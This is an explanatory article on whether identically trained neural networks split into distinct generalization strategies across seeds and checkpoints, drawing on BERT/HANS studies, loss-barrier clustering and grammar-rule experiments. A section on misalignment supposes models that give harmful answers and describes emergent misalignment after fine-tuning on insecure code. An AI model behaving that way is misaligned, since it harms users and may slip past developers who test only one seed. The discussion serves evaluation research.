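# Do Identically Trained Networks Fall into Distinct Kinds? Generalization Across Seeds and Checkpoints, and What It Says About Misalignment

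## What does it mean for trained networks to differ in kind rather than degree?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each meant to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of examples. Because this process is partly random, two networks trained with the same code, data and settings end up slightly different. They usually score about the same on data like their training data, but can give very different answers on unfamiliar data. Sometimes the scores of a set of such networks on unfamiliar data cluster around two values, with few in between.

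The explanation for this bunching matters to people who study misalignment, the problem of AI systems behaving in ways or pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. Training may produce two distinct kinds of model, one misaligned and one aligned. Or perhaps all models lie on a single scale, and the two bunches come from how researchers measured them.

### Seeds, runs and checkpoints

A *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices of training, mainly the initial weights and the order of the examples. A *run* is one complete training of one model with one seed. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved at some step of a run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trains small language models in five sizes, with ten runs per size that share code, settings and source text but differ in the seed. Each run lasts 143,000 steps and leaves 154 checkpoints: one of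 the untrained network, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every thousand steps. A new seed changes the training sequences as well as their order, because the program shuffles documents before packing them into sequences.

### How training data can leave an answer open

In an invented task, a network must answer yes or no when given a four-digit number. The training numbers labeled yes begin and end with 7, like 7417, and those labeled no begin and end with 2, like 2952. The middle digits are random. Two rules fit these data perfectly, one using only the first digit and the other using only the last.

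New numbers of the same two forms are *in-distribution* test data, meaning data like the training data, and both rules get all of them right. The number 7412 is *out-of-distribution* because it differs systematically from the training data. The first-digit rule gives yes for 7412 and the last-digit rule gives no, whereas both rules give the same answer for every training number. A *diagnostic set* is a set of test items like this one, built so that different rules give different answers. A model's *generalization strategy* is the rule or heuristic that its out-of-distribution answers follow.

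A network with only two weights shows how identical training can leave room for different rules. Let $x_1$ be +1 if the first digit is 7 and −1 if it is 2, and let $x_2$ be the same for the last digit. The network computes $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and answers yes when $z$ is positive. In the training data $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, so $z = (w_1 + w_2)x_1$ and the loss depends only on the sum of the weights. On the diagnostic set $x_2 = -x_1$, so $z = (w_1 - w_2)x_1$ and the answer depends only on their difference, $d = w_1 - w_2$. Plain gradient descent, the basic method for adjusting weights, moves both weights by the same amount at every step because the two inputs are identical in every training example. The difference therefore keeps the value the seed gave it. The model follows the first-digit rule on every diagnostic item if $d$ is positive and the last-digit rule if $d$ is negative. Longer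 training or more data of the same kind would not change this.

The usual name for this general condition, underspecification, comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different predictors with about the same expected error on data like the training data. They compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which is the situation of the two weights above. They distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which a bad rule predicts well on the training data. For example, a skin-lesion classifier may rely on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions, because the ink does predict the label in the training images. If structural failure were the only problem, identically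 trained models should all show the same defect, so divergence between seeds points to underspecification.

Each possible setting of a network's weights can be treated as a point in a space. A *basin* is a region of that space whose models can be joined by straight lines without a rise in loss. All well-trained versions of the toy network lie in one basin, because the training loss depends only on $w_1 + w_2$ and a straight line from a first-digit model to a last-digit model can keep that sum constant. Two models can therefore give opposite answers on a diagnostic set and still lie in the same basin. Networks with many layers have more complicated loss surfaces, so experiments are needed to determine whether such models lie in separate basins.

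### Dispositions, taxa, dimensions and indicators

A *disposition*, as used here, is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) discusses at length, is a glass that would shatter if struck. The glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. Packing material can mask this fragility by keeping the glass whole when it is struck. Fragility can also be mimicked, as when a sturdy dish breaks because a bystander tears it apart on hearing it struck. Similarly, a toy network given only in-distribution numbers never shows which digit it relies on, though the tendency is there. An output filter could mask a tendency to give harmful answers, and a single harmful answer might not come from a lasting tendency.

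Dispositions can also come in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an account by the philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, on which one thing is more disposed than another to break when struck if it would break in a greater proportion of the possible cases of striking. It is hard to say how to count such cases. Counting is easy for a model and a fixed list of prompts, but somebody still has to choose the list. Models that differ in degree may or may not fall into distinct kinds, because the proportions could spread evenly over a population of models or sit near two values.

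The clearest vocabulary for kinds and degrees comes from psychology, where researchers have argued for decades over whether, say, depressed people form a separate group. Ruscio and Wang (2022), in *Taxometric Analysis*, explain that dogs and cats differ in kind, while tall and short people differ in degree. A *taxon* (plural *taxa*) is a real category underlying the measurements, such as dogs, which a case either belongs to or does not. A *dimension* is an underlying quantity, such as height, that cases have more or less of, with no natural boundary. Both are latent, so researchers infer them from *indicators*, which are measured behaviours used as evidence of a taxon or dimension. A person's score on a scale of depressive symptoms is an indicator of depression, whether depression is a taxon or a dimension. A model's share of first-digit answers is an indicator in the same sense.

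Ruscio (2015), in *Taxometrics*, warns against inferring latent structure from manifest structure, the shape of a particular data set, because that shape depends on the choice of measure. Clinicians can sort people into psychopaths and non-psychopaths for practical purposes whether or not that division exists in nature.

### Scores, mechanisms and categories

Saying that networks "fall into two groups" can mean any of three things. The scores may be *bimodal*, meaning their distribution has two peaks with fewer cases between them. The models may compute their answers through two different internal mechanisms. Or the models may belong to two underlying categories. People easily confuse these claims, but variants of the digit task show that each can be true while the other two are false.

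Scores can have two peaks even when the networks differ only in degree. Suppose that the difference $d$ follows a bell curve across seeds, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a model's score is its percentage of first-digit answers on the diagnostic set. Half the seeds score 100 and half score 0. This distribution is as bimodal as possible, yet every model computes the same form of weighted sum, and the quantity that varies between them has a single peak, at the supposed boundary. A model with $d = 0.01$ is almost identical to one with $d = -0.01$ but gets the opposite score, and it gets the same score as a model with $d = 2$, which is quite different from it. If the same networks instead say yes with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$, a model with $d = 1$ gives the first-digit answer about 73% of the time and a model with $d = 0.01$ about half the time. The scores then have a single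 peak around 50, even though the weights are unchanged.

Ruscio and Wang list threshold effects among the things that can produce a category, so it is fair to ask why the toy network's threshold doesn't give it two categories. The reason is that this threshold applies when the answer is read out, where it turns any difference, however slight, into all or nothing. If the threshold were in training instead, so that a small early lead for one weight grew until the other weight hardly mattered, the finished models would lie far to either side of zero with almost none near it, and the case for two kinds would be much better.

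Mechanisms can differ without affecting the scores. One way to follow the first-digit rule is to read the first position. Another is to count the 7s in the whole number and subtract the 7s among the last three digits, which leaves 1 if the first digit is 7 and 0 if it is 2. The two methods agree on every possible input. Suppose every model blends them, in proportions that vary smoothly from seed to seed. Every model then scores 100, so the scores form a single peak. There are two mechanisms, but the models don't divide into two kinds, because each uses some of both.

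Finally, categories can exist even when neither scores nor mechanisms reveal them. Ruscio uses the example of men and women, who overlap considerably in height, voice pitch and nonverbal sensitivity but are still two groups. For the digit task, suppose a training program uses the seed to toss a coin, adding half a unit to $d$ on heads and subtracting half a unit on tails, on top of the same bell-shaped variation as before. Suppose also that the models again answer by chance. The groups' centres are one standard deviation apart, so close that the scores have a single peak, and all the models compute the same weighted sum. There are still two groups, because each model got either heads or tails. Detecting groups like these takes several indicators and statistical tests designed for the purpose.

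Whether the coin-toss groups count as kinds is open to dispute, partly because definitions differ. *A conceptual and psychometric framework for distinguishing categories and dimensions* (De Boeck, Wilson and Acton, 2005) requires that a category's members be alike and that the difference between categories be qualitative. The heads and tails models meet neither requirement, since they vary a good deal within each group and the groups differ only in their average $d$. Ruscio, following Paul Meehl, the psychologist who invented the tests for taxa, lets cases vary along dimensions within a taxon and requires only that the boundary be non-arbitrary. "Taxon" has that weaker meaning in what follows. A set of models that fails this standard also fails the stricter one, but a set that passes may still consist of two groups that differ rather little.

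### Which population the claim is about

A claim that models come in kinds must also specify a population of models. Three are in common use: many seeds of one recipe (the same architecture, data and settings), many checkpoints of one run, and many different models, such as those of several developers. Van der Wal and colleagues measure the first two separately. They measure inter-seed agreement by comparing the answers of the same model trained with different seeds, and self-consistency by comparing a run's last checkpoint with its earlier ones. Both measures use Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

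Results for one population need not carry over to another. In the digit task, $d$ never moves during training, so all checkpoints of a run have the same all-or-nothing score, while the seeds split evenly between the two scores. If every run instead started with the last-digit rule and switched to the first-digit rule after a few corrective examples, the scores would have two peaks across the checkpoints of any one run and one peak across the finished models. Psychologists face the same problem when they study individuals over time. *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* points out that if 20% of a population smoke, it does not follow that everyone smokes for 20% of their life. That inference would require every individual to obey the same dynamics and to have statistical characteristics that stay constant over time, and training is designed to change those characteristics.

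Two peaks across checkpoints can also appear simply because a behaviour changed quickly. If a behaviour rises smoothly from rare to common over 2,000 steps of a 143,000-step run, and the program saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, only two or three checkpoints will fall within the rise. In the rest, the behaviour will be either rare or common.

When the sample contains many different models, two peaks may appear because half the models were trained on one sort of data and half on another. That could be a real division among the models in use, but it wouldn't show whether a single training recipe produces two kinds.

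### What hangs on the answer for misalignment

Suppose that twenty training runs of the same recipe produce networks that give harmful answers to 5% of test prompts on average. Every network might do so 5% of the time, in which case a developer can learn about the rest by testing any one. Or one network might give harmful answers every time and the other nineteen never, in which case a developer who tests only one has a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong. This difference has come to matter in practice with *emergent misalignment*, the broad misaligned behaviour that follows fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) on a narrow task such as writing insecure code.

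If misaligned dispositions form a taxon, the natural tool is a detector, a test for whether a given model belongs to it. A detector is hard to use without the *base rate*, the share of models that belong to the taxon. Suppose 1% of models belong, and the detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 models, it flags 95 correctly and 495 wrongly, so about five in six alarms are false. A safety team that believed in a taxon would also have reason to look for a decisive event in training. Ruscio and Wang trace categories to the presence or absence of one particular cause, or to causes that accumulate, interact or cross a threshold, whereas several influences that simply add up tend to produce a dimension.

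If networks differ in degree, they should be measured on a scale, but a yes-or-no decision about releasing a model also needs a cutoff, which the scale cannot supply. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* explains that, for psychiatric traits, a true category calls for finding the value that separates the groups, while a cutoff on a continuum has to rest on outside criteria. For a language model, those criteria might be the harm a given rate of bad answers would do and the number of people who will use the model. Two developers could then choose different cutoffs while agreeing on every fact about the model, and a model just under either cutoff would be barely safer than one just over it.

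## Do identically fine-tuned text classifiers fall into separate groups?

Ordinary English sentences, like the four-digit numbers, can fit more than one rule. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned a hundred copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and used the same data. The seed changed only the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the classifier, a small added layer that turns BERT's output into a label.

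The task was natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. The training pairs came from a large collection called MNLI. The hundred models performed almost identically on new MNLI pairs. Their accuracies ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two models agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. On 72% of the pairs, either all hundred models were right or all hundred were wrong.

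### The HANS diagnostic set

McCoy and Linzen had earlier built HANS with Ellie Pavlick, a diagnostic set that tests for three shortcuts a model can learn from MNLI. The first, lexical overlap, is to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. This fails when the premise is "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer visited the doctor". The second, constituent overlap, is to accept any hypothesis that forms a complete grammatical unit of the premise. This fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which doesn't imply that the artist slept. The third, subsequence overlap, is to accept any unbroken string of words from the premise. A model that always follows one of these shortcuts scores 0% on the pairs chosen so that the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and a model that guesses scores 50%.

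The hundred models behaved fairly consistently on most of HANS, but not on the pairs that defeat lexical overlap. On swaps of subject and object, like the doctor and the lawyer, accuracy ran from 0.0% to 66.2%. The results of McCoy and colleagues for all five types of such pairs, in per cent, were:

| Type of pair | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
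| Prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| Conjunction | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| Passive | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| All five types together | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |

The scores vary widely, but McCoy and colleagues never claimed that they had two peaks, and the paper's summary figures give little reason to think so. If the hundred overall scores had clustered at 5% and 55%, their standard deviation would have been about 25 points. If they had been spread evenly between those limits, it would have been about 14. It was actually 12, so most models were somewhere in the middle. The scores on swapped subjects and objects are concentrated towards the bottom of their range, with a long tail of higher scores.

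No model scored high either. The best of the hundred got 55% overall, hardly better than guessing. None of them had mastered the syntax, so the difference between them is closer to how much each relied on a bad shortcut than to the digit networks' split between a right rule and a wrong one.

### Real differences and test-set noise

Some differences in accuracy between seeds arise only from which examples happen to be in the test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled pictures, changing only the seed. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the test set in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

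To see why, treat each test picture as a biased coin, where $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that get picture $i$ wrong. If errors on different pictures are independent, the variance of the score on $n$ pictures is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

For fully trained networks this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. The variance left after subtracting the predicted amount (and a tiny correction for the size of the test set) reflects real differences in quality, which Jordan estimated to have a standard deviation of 0.033 points. By this estimate, when many seeds are compared on an ordinary test set, the best one scores highest mostly by chance.

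The same calculation shows that independent errors can't explain the spread in the HANS results. With a mean accuracy of 19%, they could produce a standard deviation of 17 points only if the test contained about five swapped pairs, and HANS contains far more. A model that gets one swap wrong must therefore tend to get others wrong. Jordan found a milder version of this in image classifiers but left the reason open. Across 1,000 runs of a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the real standard deviation was 0.034 points on the usual validation pictures and 0.257 on sketches.

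### Measuring the barrier between two models

McCoy and colleagues guessed that the variation came from many local minima, places on the loss surface where no small change of the weights lowers the loss. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined that surface using the same hundred models. Their method begins with two trained models, whose weights are $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and mixes them number by number:

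$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, each weight is the average of the two models' corresponding weights. Juneja and colleagues moved $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and measured the loss of each blend on 512 MNLI validation examples, without training the blends further.

They first compared the five models that scored best on the lexical-overlap part of HANS with the five that scored worst. Blends of two good models or two bad models kept a low loss on MNLI, but blends of a good and a bad model had a higher loss than either parent. This was surprising because studies of image classifiers had suggested that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights end up in the same basin.

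The usual measure of such a rise is the barrier height. It is the largest amount by which the loss of a blend exceeds the corresponding weighted average of the losses at the two ends:

$$\mathrm{BH}(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\sup_{0\le\alpha\le 1}\Big[L(\theta_\alpha)-\big(\alpha L(\theta_A)+(1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\big)\Big].$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\sup$ stands for the largest value over all the permitted blends. This measure can miss a hump in the middle of the line. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points are 0.50, 0.40, 0.46, 0.40 and 0.50. No blend is worse than the ends, so the barrier height is zero, even though the line crosses two separate dips. Juneja and colleagues therefore introduced the convexity gap, the greatest barrier height on any stretch of the line:

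$$\mathrm{CG}(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\sup_{0\le\beta,\gamma\le 1}\mathrm{BH}\big(\gamma\theta_A+(1-\gamma)\theta_B,\;\beta\theta_A+(1-\beta)\theta_B\big).$$

In the example, the stretch between the two dips has a barrier of 0.46 − 0.40 = 0.06, and that is the convexity gap.

A hundred models make 4,950 pairs. Juneja and colleagues treated the gap for each pair as a distance and applied spectral clustering, which places models with small gaps close together on a kind of map and then divides the map into groups. An algorithm set to find two groups will return two whether or not the data contain them. The better evidence is the table of distances, where Juneja and colleagues could see blocks of models with low gaps among themselves and higher gaps to the rest.

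### A large group and a small one

The 12 models in the smaller group, out of a hundred, averaged 9.6% accuracy (standard deviation 3.3 points) on the pairs where relying on lexical overlap gives the wrong answer. The others averaged 30.1% (standard deviation 11 points). Juneja and colleagues call the smaller group syntax-unaware because its models more or less ignore word order.

The large group is called syntax-aware, but the label is too flattering. Its members tended to do worse on pairs where relying on constituent overlap gives the wrong answer, probably because a model has to recognize grammatical units before it can misuse them. The small group may have avoided that error because its members didn't recognize those units. Performance on subsequence overlap matched the groups less well.

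Grouping the networks by their weights, without using HANS, therefore predicts their behaviour on HANS. This is stronger evidence for separate groups than a bump in a histogram of scores. But the reported means and standard deviations imply that group membership accounts for only about 29% of the variance in the lexical-overlap scores, and nearly all the rest lies within the large group. No member of the small group scored above about 16%, but if the large group's scores follow a bell curve, about one in ten of its members also scored below 16%. If both groups followed bell curves with the reported means and standard deviations, and the large group made up 88% of the networks, the combined scores would form one large peak near 30% and a slight bump near 10%. Juneja and colleagues describe the low scores as a heavy tail.

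In a footnote, they describe the connection between group membership and generalization as continuous. Models in the better-generalizing group that lie near its boundary behave somewhat more like the models across it. Their main plot fits this, since it shows each model's HANS score against its relative distance from the two group centres instead of against a group label. One would not expect such a gradient if the groups were as distinct as dogs and cats. Ruscio's weaker definition of a taxon allows variation within groups, so the footnote doesn't rule out two taxa. But a single dimension, with more models at one end, would produce the same gradient.

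The groups also differed slightly on ordinary MNLI pairs, where the large group averaged 84.4% and the small one 83.9%, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The small group might therefore just have been trained less well. Juneja and colleagues replied that the groups separate more clearly on HANS, and that doing well against constituent overlap goes with doing slightly worse on MNLI. The second reply is more convincing, because a difference in overall quality should move all the scores in the same direction. The half-point difference also qualifies Jordan's lesson a little, since some of the in-distribution variation among these models seems to be real. The evidence is not quite clean, because Juneja and colleagues measured both the barriers and the MNLI accuracies on the same validation set.

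### Paraphrases and grammatical judgements

Juneja and colleagues repeated the experiment with a hundred models fine-tuned on Quora Question Pairs, where the task is to detect duplicate questions. The diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP, reorders the words of questions, which may change their meaning, as in "Can a doctor sue a lawyer?" and "Can a lawyer sue a doctor?" The models again fell into two groups, and a model's group predicted its performance on the reordered questions.

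The groups differed only slightly in behaviour, however. On the diagnostic set, their average F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.436 and 0.424. On ordinary questions, the averages were 0.879 and 0.872, a larger gap relative to the variation within each group. Juneja and colleagues conceded that sensitivity to word order may not be the right way to describe how these models differ. The paraphrase result is better evidence for separate regions of weight space than for separate generalization strategies.

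The third task was to judge whether English sentences from a collection called CoLA are grammatical. The training examples come from one set of linguistics papers and the diagnostic examples from another. One of the 48 models accounted for all the substantial convexity gaps. It also generalized best, scoring 0.576 on the diagnostic examples against an average of 0.537 for the rest. The score is a correlation between the model's judgements and the right answers. The model performed no differently from the others on in-distribution examples.

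One model out of 48 is weak evidence for a group. Its diagnostic score was 2.6 standard deviations above the average, but if scores followed a bell curve, about a fifth of samples this size would include at least one that high. The barrier around the model is more unusual than its score. Juneja and colleagues had also chosen the training program for this task because it gave more pronounced barriers. That made sense for studying barriers, but it makes the result a poor guide to how common they are.

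### Movement between groups during training

If the groups are temporary, models in the weaker one should leave it with more training. Juneja and colleagues checked this at three points during fine-tuning on the question pairs. Some models in the weaker group that were near the boundary drifted towards the larger group, while models near the middle of either group moved closer to its centre.

The study's best evidence for more than continuous variation is that a small difference early in training became larger for most models, as would happen if a threshold in training produced two kinds. But the runs lasted only three epochs (passes through the training data), so they can't show that the groups would persist through much longer training. Also, the models that became more fixed in their groups were the paraphrase models, whose diagnostic scores differed little.

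### How much a barrier can show

The grouping depends on how the model was trained. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, but its developers pretrained it for longer and with a slightly different objective. When Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned it on MNLI, it did much better than BERT on lexical overlap. The barriers between models were about as large as BERT's, but they didn't divide the models into clear groups. The clustering algorithm still returned two groups, so the output of such an algorithm isn't enough to show that distinct groups exist.

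A change in fine-tuning had a similar effect on BERT. Juneja and colleagues first trained only the classifier, with BERT's weights fixed, and then trained everything together. The convexity gaps shrank and the strong clustering disappeared, apart from a slight outlier. Training the classifier alone has a single best region of solutions, so all the runs started the second stage from roughly the same place. If a modest change to the first steps of training can remove the groups, they depend on that training procedure and are not a general property of BERT or the task.

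The groups are separate only along straight lines between models. Juneja and colleagues found curved paths between the good and bad models along which the MNLI loss barely changed, although the HANS loss rose. They also found that Euclidean distance between weights grouped the models about as well as the convexity gap did, and that there was no sharp division between convexity gaps within groups and those across groups.

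Straight lines can also mislead because networks have symmetries. If a network's neurons are listed in a different order and the connections rearranged to match, it computes exactly the same thing, yet a blend of the original and the reordered copy may be useless. Juneja and colleagues looked for reorderings that would line their models up better and found none, which is some evidence that ordering was not the problem, but networks have other symmetries too. According to *BUMP* (2026), a study of blended networks, Theus and colleagues were the first to demonstrate straight low-loss connections between transformers, the family that includes BERT, which they did in 2025 by allowing for a broader class of symmetries. A barrier between two transformers is therefore weak evidence of a difference in kind unless their behaviour also differs.

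### Runs that failed to train

Two peaks can also appear simply because some runs fail. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, studied the larger version of BERT, which was notorious for giving very different results from one seed to the next. They counted a run as failed if its final model did no better than always giving the most common answer.

On CoLA, 25 runs with the standard recipe had a mean score of 45.6 and a standard deviation of 25.6, on a scale where giving the same answer every time scores 0. Six runs at 0 and nineteen at 60 would give the same mean and standard deviation. The real scores no doubt varied more than that, but probably about a quarter of the runs had learned nothing useful and the rest had learned the task.

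Mosbach and colleagues traced the failures to vanishing gradients. The gradient determines how training changes each weight, and in the failed runs it was close to zero in the lower layers, so those layers hardly learned. The training loss stayed near $\ln 2$, the value for guessing between two answers. Part of the cause was that Adam, the optimizer that sets the size of each training step, lacked a correction that keeps the first steps from being too large. When Mosbach and colleagues restored the correction and trained for 20 epochs instead of three, the standard deviation on CoLA fell from 25.6 to 1.8, and the mean rose to 62.1.

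On a map of the loss surface, the failed models lay in a valley with a poor training loss, and a barrier separated it from the valley of the successful models. Two clusters of scores with a barrier between them can therefore just mean that some runs worked and others didn't. Jordan compared the two sizes of BERT over 1,000 runs each on a small paraphrase task and estimated the real standard deviation at 2.08 points for the large model and 0.21 for the smaller one.

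Failed optimization can't explain the groups on MNLI. Those models were the smaller version of BERT, in which Mosbach and colleagues saw no instability, and all hundred had learned the training task about equally well. But Juneja and colleagues went too far when they suggested that a split between generalization strategies might explain the two peaks that Mosbach and colleagues had found on CoLA, because failed optimization already explains those. Researchers who find two peaks across seeds should check the training loss for failed runs before looking for two strategies.

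Failed runs explained only part of the variation. Mosbach and colleagues also found noticeable differences in accuracy on new examples among runs that had reached almost the same training loss.

### A split from data order alone

Vision models have also produced two-peaked results. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned image models to classify whether two objects in a picture are the same. They trained on one type of object, such as squiggly outlines, and tested on others, such as handwritten characters, textured shapes and photographs. The best models used CLIP pretraining, in which a network learns to match pictures with captions.

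A vision transformer fine-tuned on squiggles scored nearly 100% on all three unfamiliar sorts of object with four of its five seeds, but much worse on all three with the fifth. A convolutional network (an older design for images) fine-tuned on handwritten characters did well with three seeds and substantially worse with two. Every initial weight in these models was fixed, so the seed changed only how the program grouped and ordered the training pictures. Tartaglini and colleagues concluded that data order determines whether a model finds the general solution.

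This is more interesting than an odd score for two reasons. The weak seeds were weak on every unfamiliar test set, as one would expect if they had learned a different rule. The strong seeds also did far better than guessing, which even the best of the hundred BERT models did not manage overall. The strong vision transformer seeds were close to perfect and the strong convolutional network seeds scored above 80%, so there was a good solution that a seed could find or miss. But five seeds are very few. Any five scores have a largest gap somewhere, and Tartaglini and colleagues noticed clear gaps in only two of the eight combinations of CLIP model and training set that they examined. With a hundred seeds of the squiggle model, the gap might fill in or remain.

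### Results since 2023

All these models are small and old by current standards, so the studies are best read as history. No one seems to have repeated the clustering experiment on a much larger language model. Later researchers have instead looked for different mechanisms inside the same BERT models, or studied how the shape of the distribution changes with model size.

Fine-tuned models are still sensitive to the seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the accuracy of fine-tuned language models over five seeds on a range of standard tasks. The variance was 18.22 on RTE, a small entailment task, but only 0.07 on the Quora questions. Much of this difference could be due to the sizes of the test sets. Jordan showed that the variance from noise in a two-way task is approximately the error rate divided by twice the number of test items. With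 the 278 items of the usual RTE development set, noise could account for at most about half of the 18.22, so some real variation probably remains. Five seeds are too few to show whether the accuracies form two peaks.

McCoy and colleagues conjectured that models would vary even more if researchers also repeated the pretraining. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested the effect of the pretraining seed in an artificial setting. They pretrained a small transformer 278 times on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never gave it the coordinates. They then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the out-of-distribution test examples mixed the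 two.

The final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Yang and Park use cutoffs at 0.205, 0.30 and 0.40 to sort the runs into four tiers, which they call bad, boundary, good and super. These tiers contain 216, 47, 12 and 3 runs respectively, and they don't by themselves show that the runs fall into distinct kinds. The distribution looks like the long tail of the HANS scores, with most models near the bottom and no sign of a second peak.

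The pretraining seed mattered more than the fine-tuning seed. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models fourteen times each, only the boundary models varied much across runs. For the rest, pretraining had largely determined how the fine-tuned model would behave on the mixed test. A hundred fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model, as in the BERT experiments, may therefore show only part of the variation that pretraining and fine-tuning together can produce.

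Yang and Park also trained a bad model to imitate the internal activity of a better one, which improved its later accuracy on the mixed test. Training it to imitate only the better model's outputs didn't help. When they repeated the first procedure with 274 different models as teachers, the pupil's accuracy had a correlation of 0.70 with the teacher's own accuracy after a form of fine-tuning that limits changes to its internal representation. So whatever passes from teacher to pupil seems to vary by degree. The transfer also worked in their tests on two real but very small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. In one pair of Pythia-160M models, accuracy on out-of-distribution questions that take two steps to answer rose from 0.256 to 0.403.

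## When does a network commit fully to one rule?

Few of the language models described so far followed a single rule throughout a diagnostic set, and most relied on a shortcut to varying degrees. Small networks trained on artificial grammar exercises are much more like the digit networks, in that many of them apply one rule to nearly every diagnostic item. Others keep changing their answers until training stops, and any classification of networks into two kinds must also account for them.

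### Two grammar exercises

The first exercise, question formation, turns a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary, a helping verb such as "does", to the front. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network could learn from such examples either the linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, or the hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause and is the one English follows. The two rules differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The linear rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the hierarchical rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

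The second exercise, tense inflection, changes a sentence from past to present. Given "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", a network has to choose between "smile" and "smiles", because "smiled" is the same for singular and plural subjects. Under the linear rule, the verb agrees with the most recent noun, which gives "My zebra behind the peacocks smile". Under the hierarchical rule, it agrees with the subject, which gives "My zebra behind the peacocks smiles". In the training sentences, the two nouns are always both singular or both plural, so either rule works.

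The question-formation task comes from an old argument in linguistics. Noam Chomsky argued that children must have an innate preference for the hierarchical rule, because they all learn it despite rarely hearing sentences that distinguish the two rules. In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (2018), McCoy, Frank and Linzen built on a 2007 study by Frank and Donald Mathis to test whether networks without that preference would learn the rule too. They trained 1,200 recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time, with 100 random starts for each combination of architecture and artificial language. The random start mattered a good deal, as most networks of one design had low accuracy on the diagnostic questions but one was almost perfect. The same researchers added tense inflection in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), where another design's accuracy on the diagnostic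 questions ranged from 17% to 90% across seeds.

### Why 0% also means following a rule

The diagnostic answer key follows English grammar, so a network that always uses the hierarchical rule scores 100% and one that always uses the linear rule scores 0%. A network that picked at random among the artificial language's four auxiliaries (do, does, don't and doesn't) would be right about a quarter of the time. The probability that it would get a hundred questions in a row wrong is $0.75^{100}$, or about one in three trillion, so a score of 0% is evidence that the network has learned something.

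McCoy, Frank and Linzen found that networks hardly ever reached 0% through some other systematic error. For most of their designs, more than 98% of the questions began with one of the two auxiliaries in the original sentence, so a network that didn't choose the main auxiliary had almost always chosen the first. In tense inflection, for most errors on the main verb, the network produced the right verb in the wrong number.

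### The sentences that favour each rule

In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024, revised 2025), Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis trained small transformers on the same tasks. They trained each network from scratch for 300,000 steps, using 50 seeds for each version of the training data. In question formation, every network reached 100% in-distribution accuracy, but results on the diagnostic questions depended on both the seed and a part of the training data unrelated to forming questions.

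That part consists of statements the network only has to copy. Some are *center-embedded*, meaning a clause interrupts the main one, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table". Others are *right-branching*, meaning any extra clause comes at the end. The training questions can't include center-embedded sentences, because those would reveal which rule is right, but the statements to copy can.

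Copying affects the choice of rule because these networks learn to predict each next word of the training text, including the statement itself. In a right-branching statement, the verb comes right after its subject, so a network can predict the verb's form from the neighbouring noun. In a center-embedded statement, the network has to keep track of the subject while it reads another clause with its own verb. Qin and colleagues argue that a tree-like representation of the sentence does this more efficiently than a record of neighbouring words.

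They tested the idea by changing the mix of copied statements while leaving the questions alone:

| Statements to copy | Usual result on diagnostic questions |
|---|---|
| All center-embedded | Strong preference for the hierarchical rule |
| 99% center-embedded, 1% right-branching | Hierarchical rule much less likely |
| 99% right-branching, 1% center-embedded | 0%, the linear rule |
| All right-branching | About 25%, neither rule |

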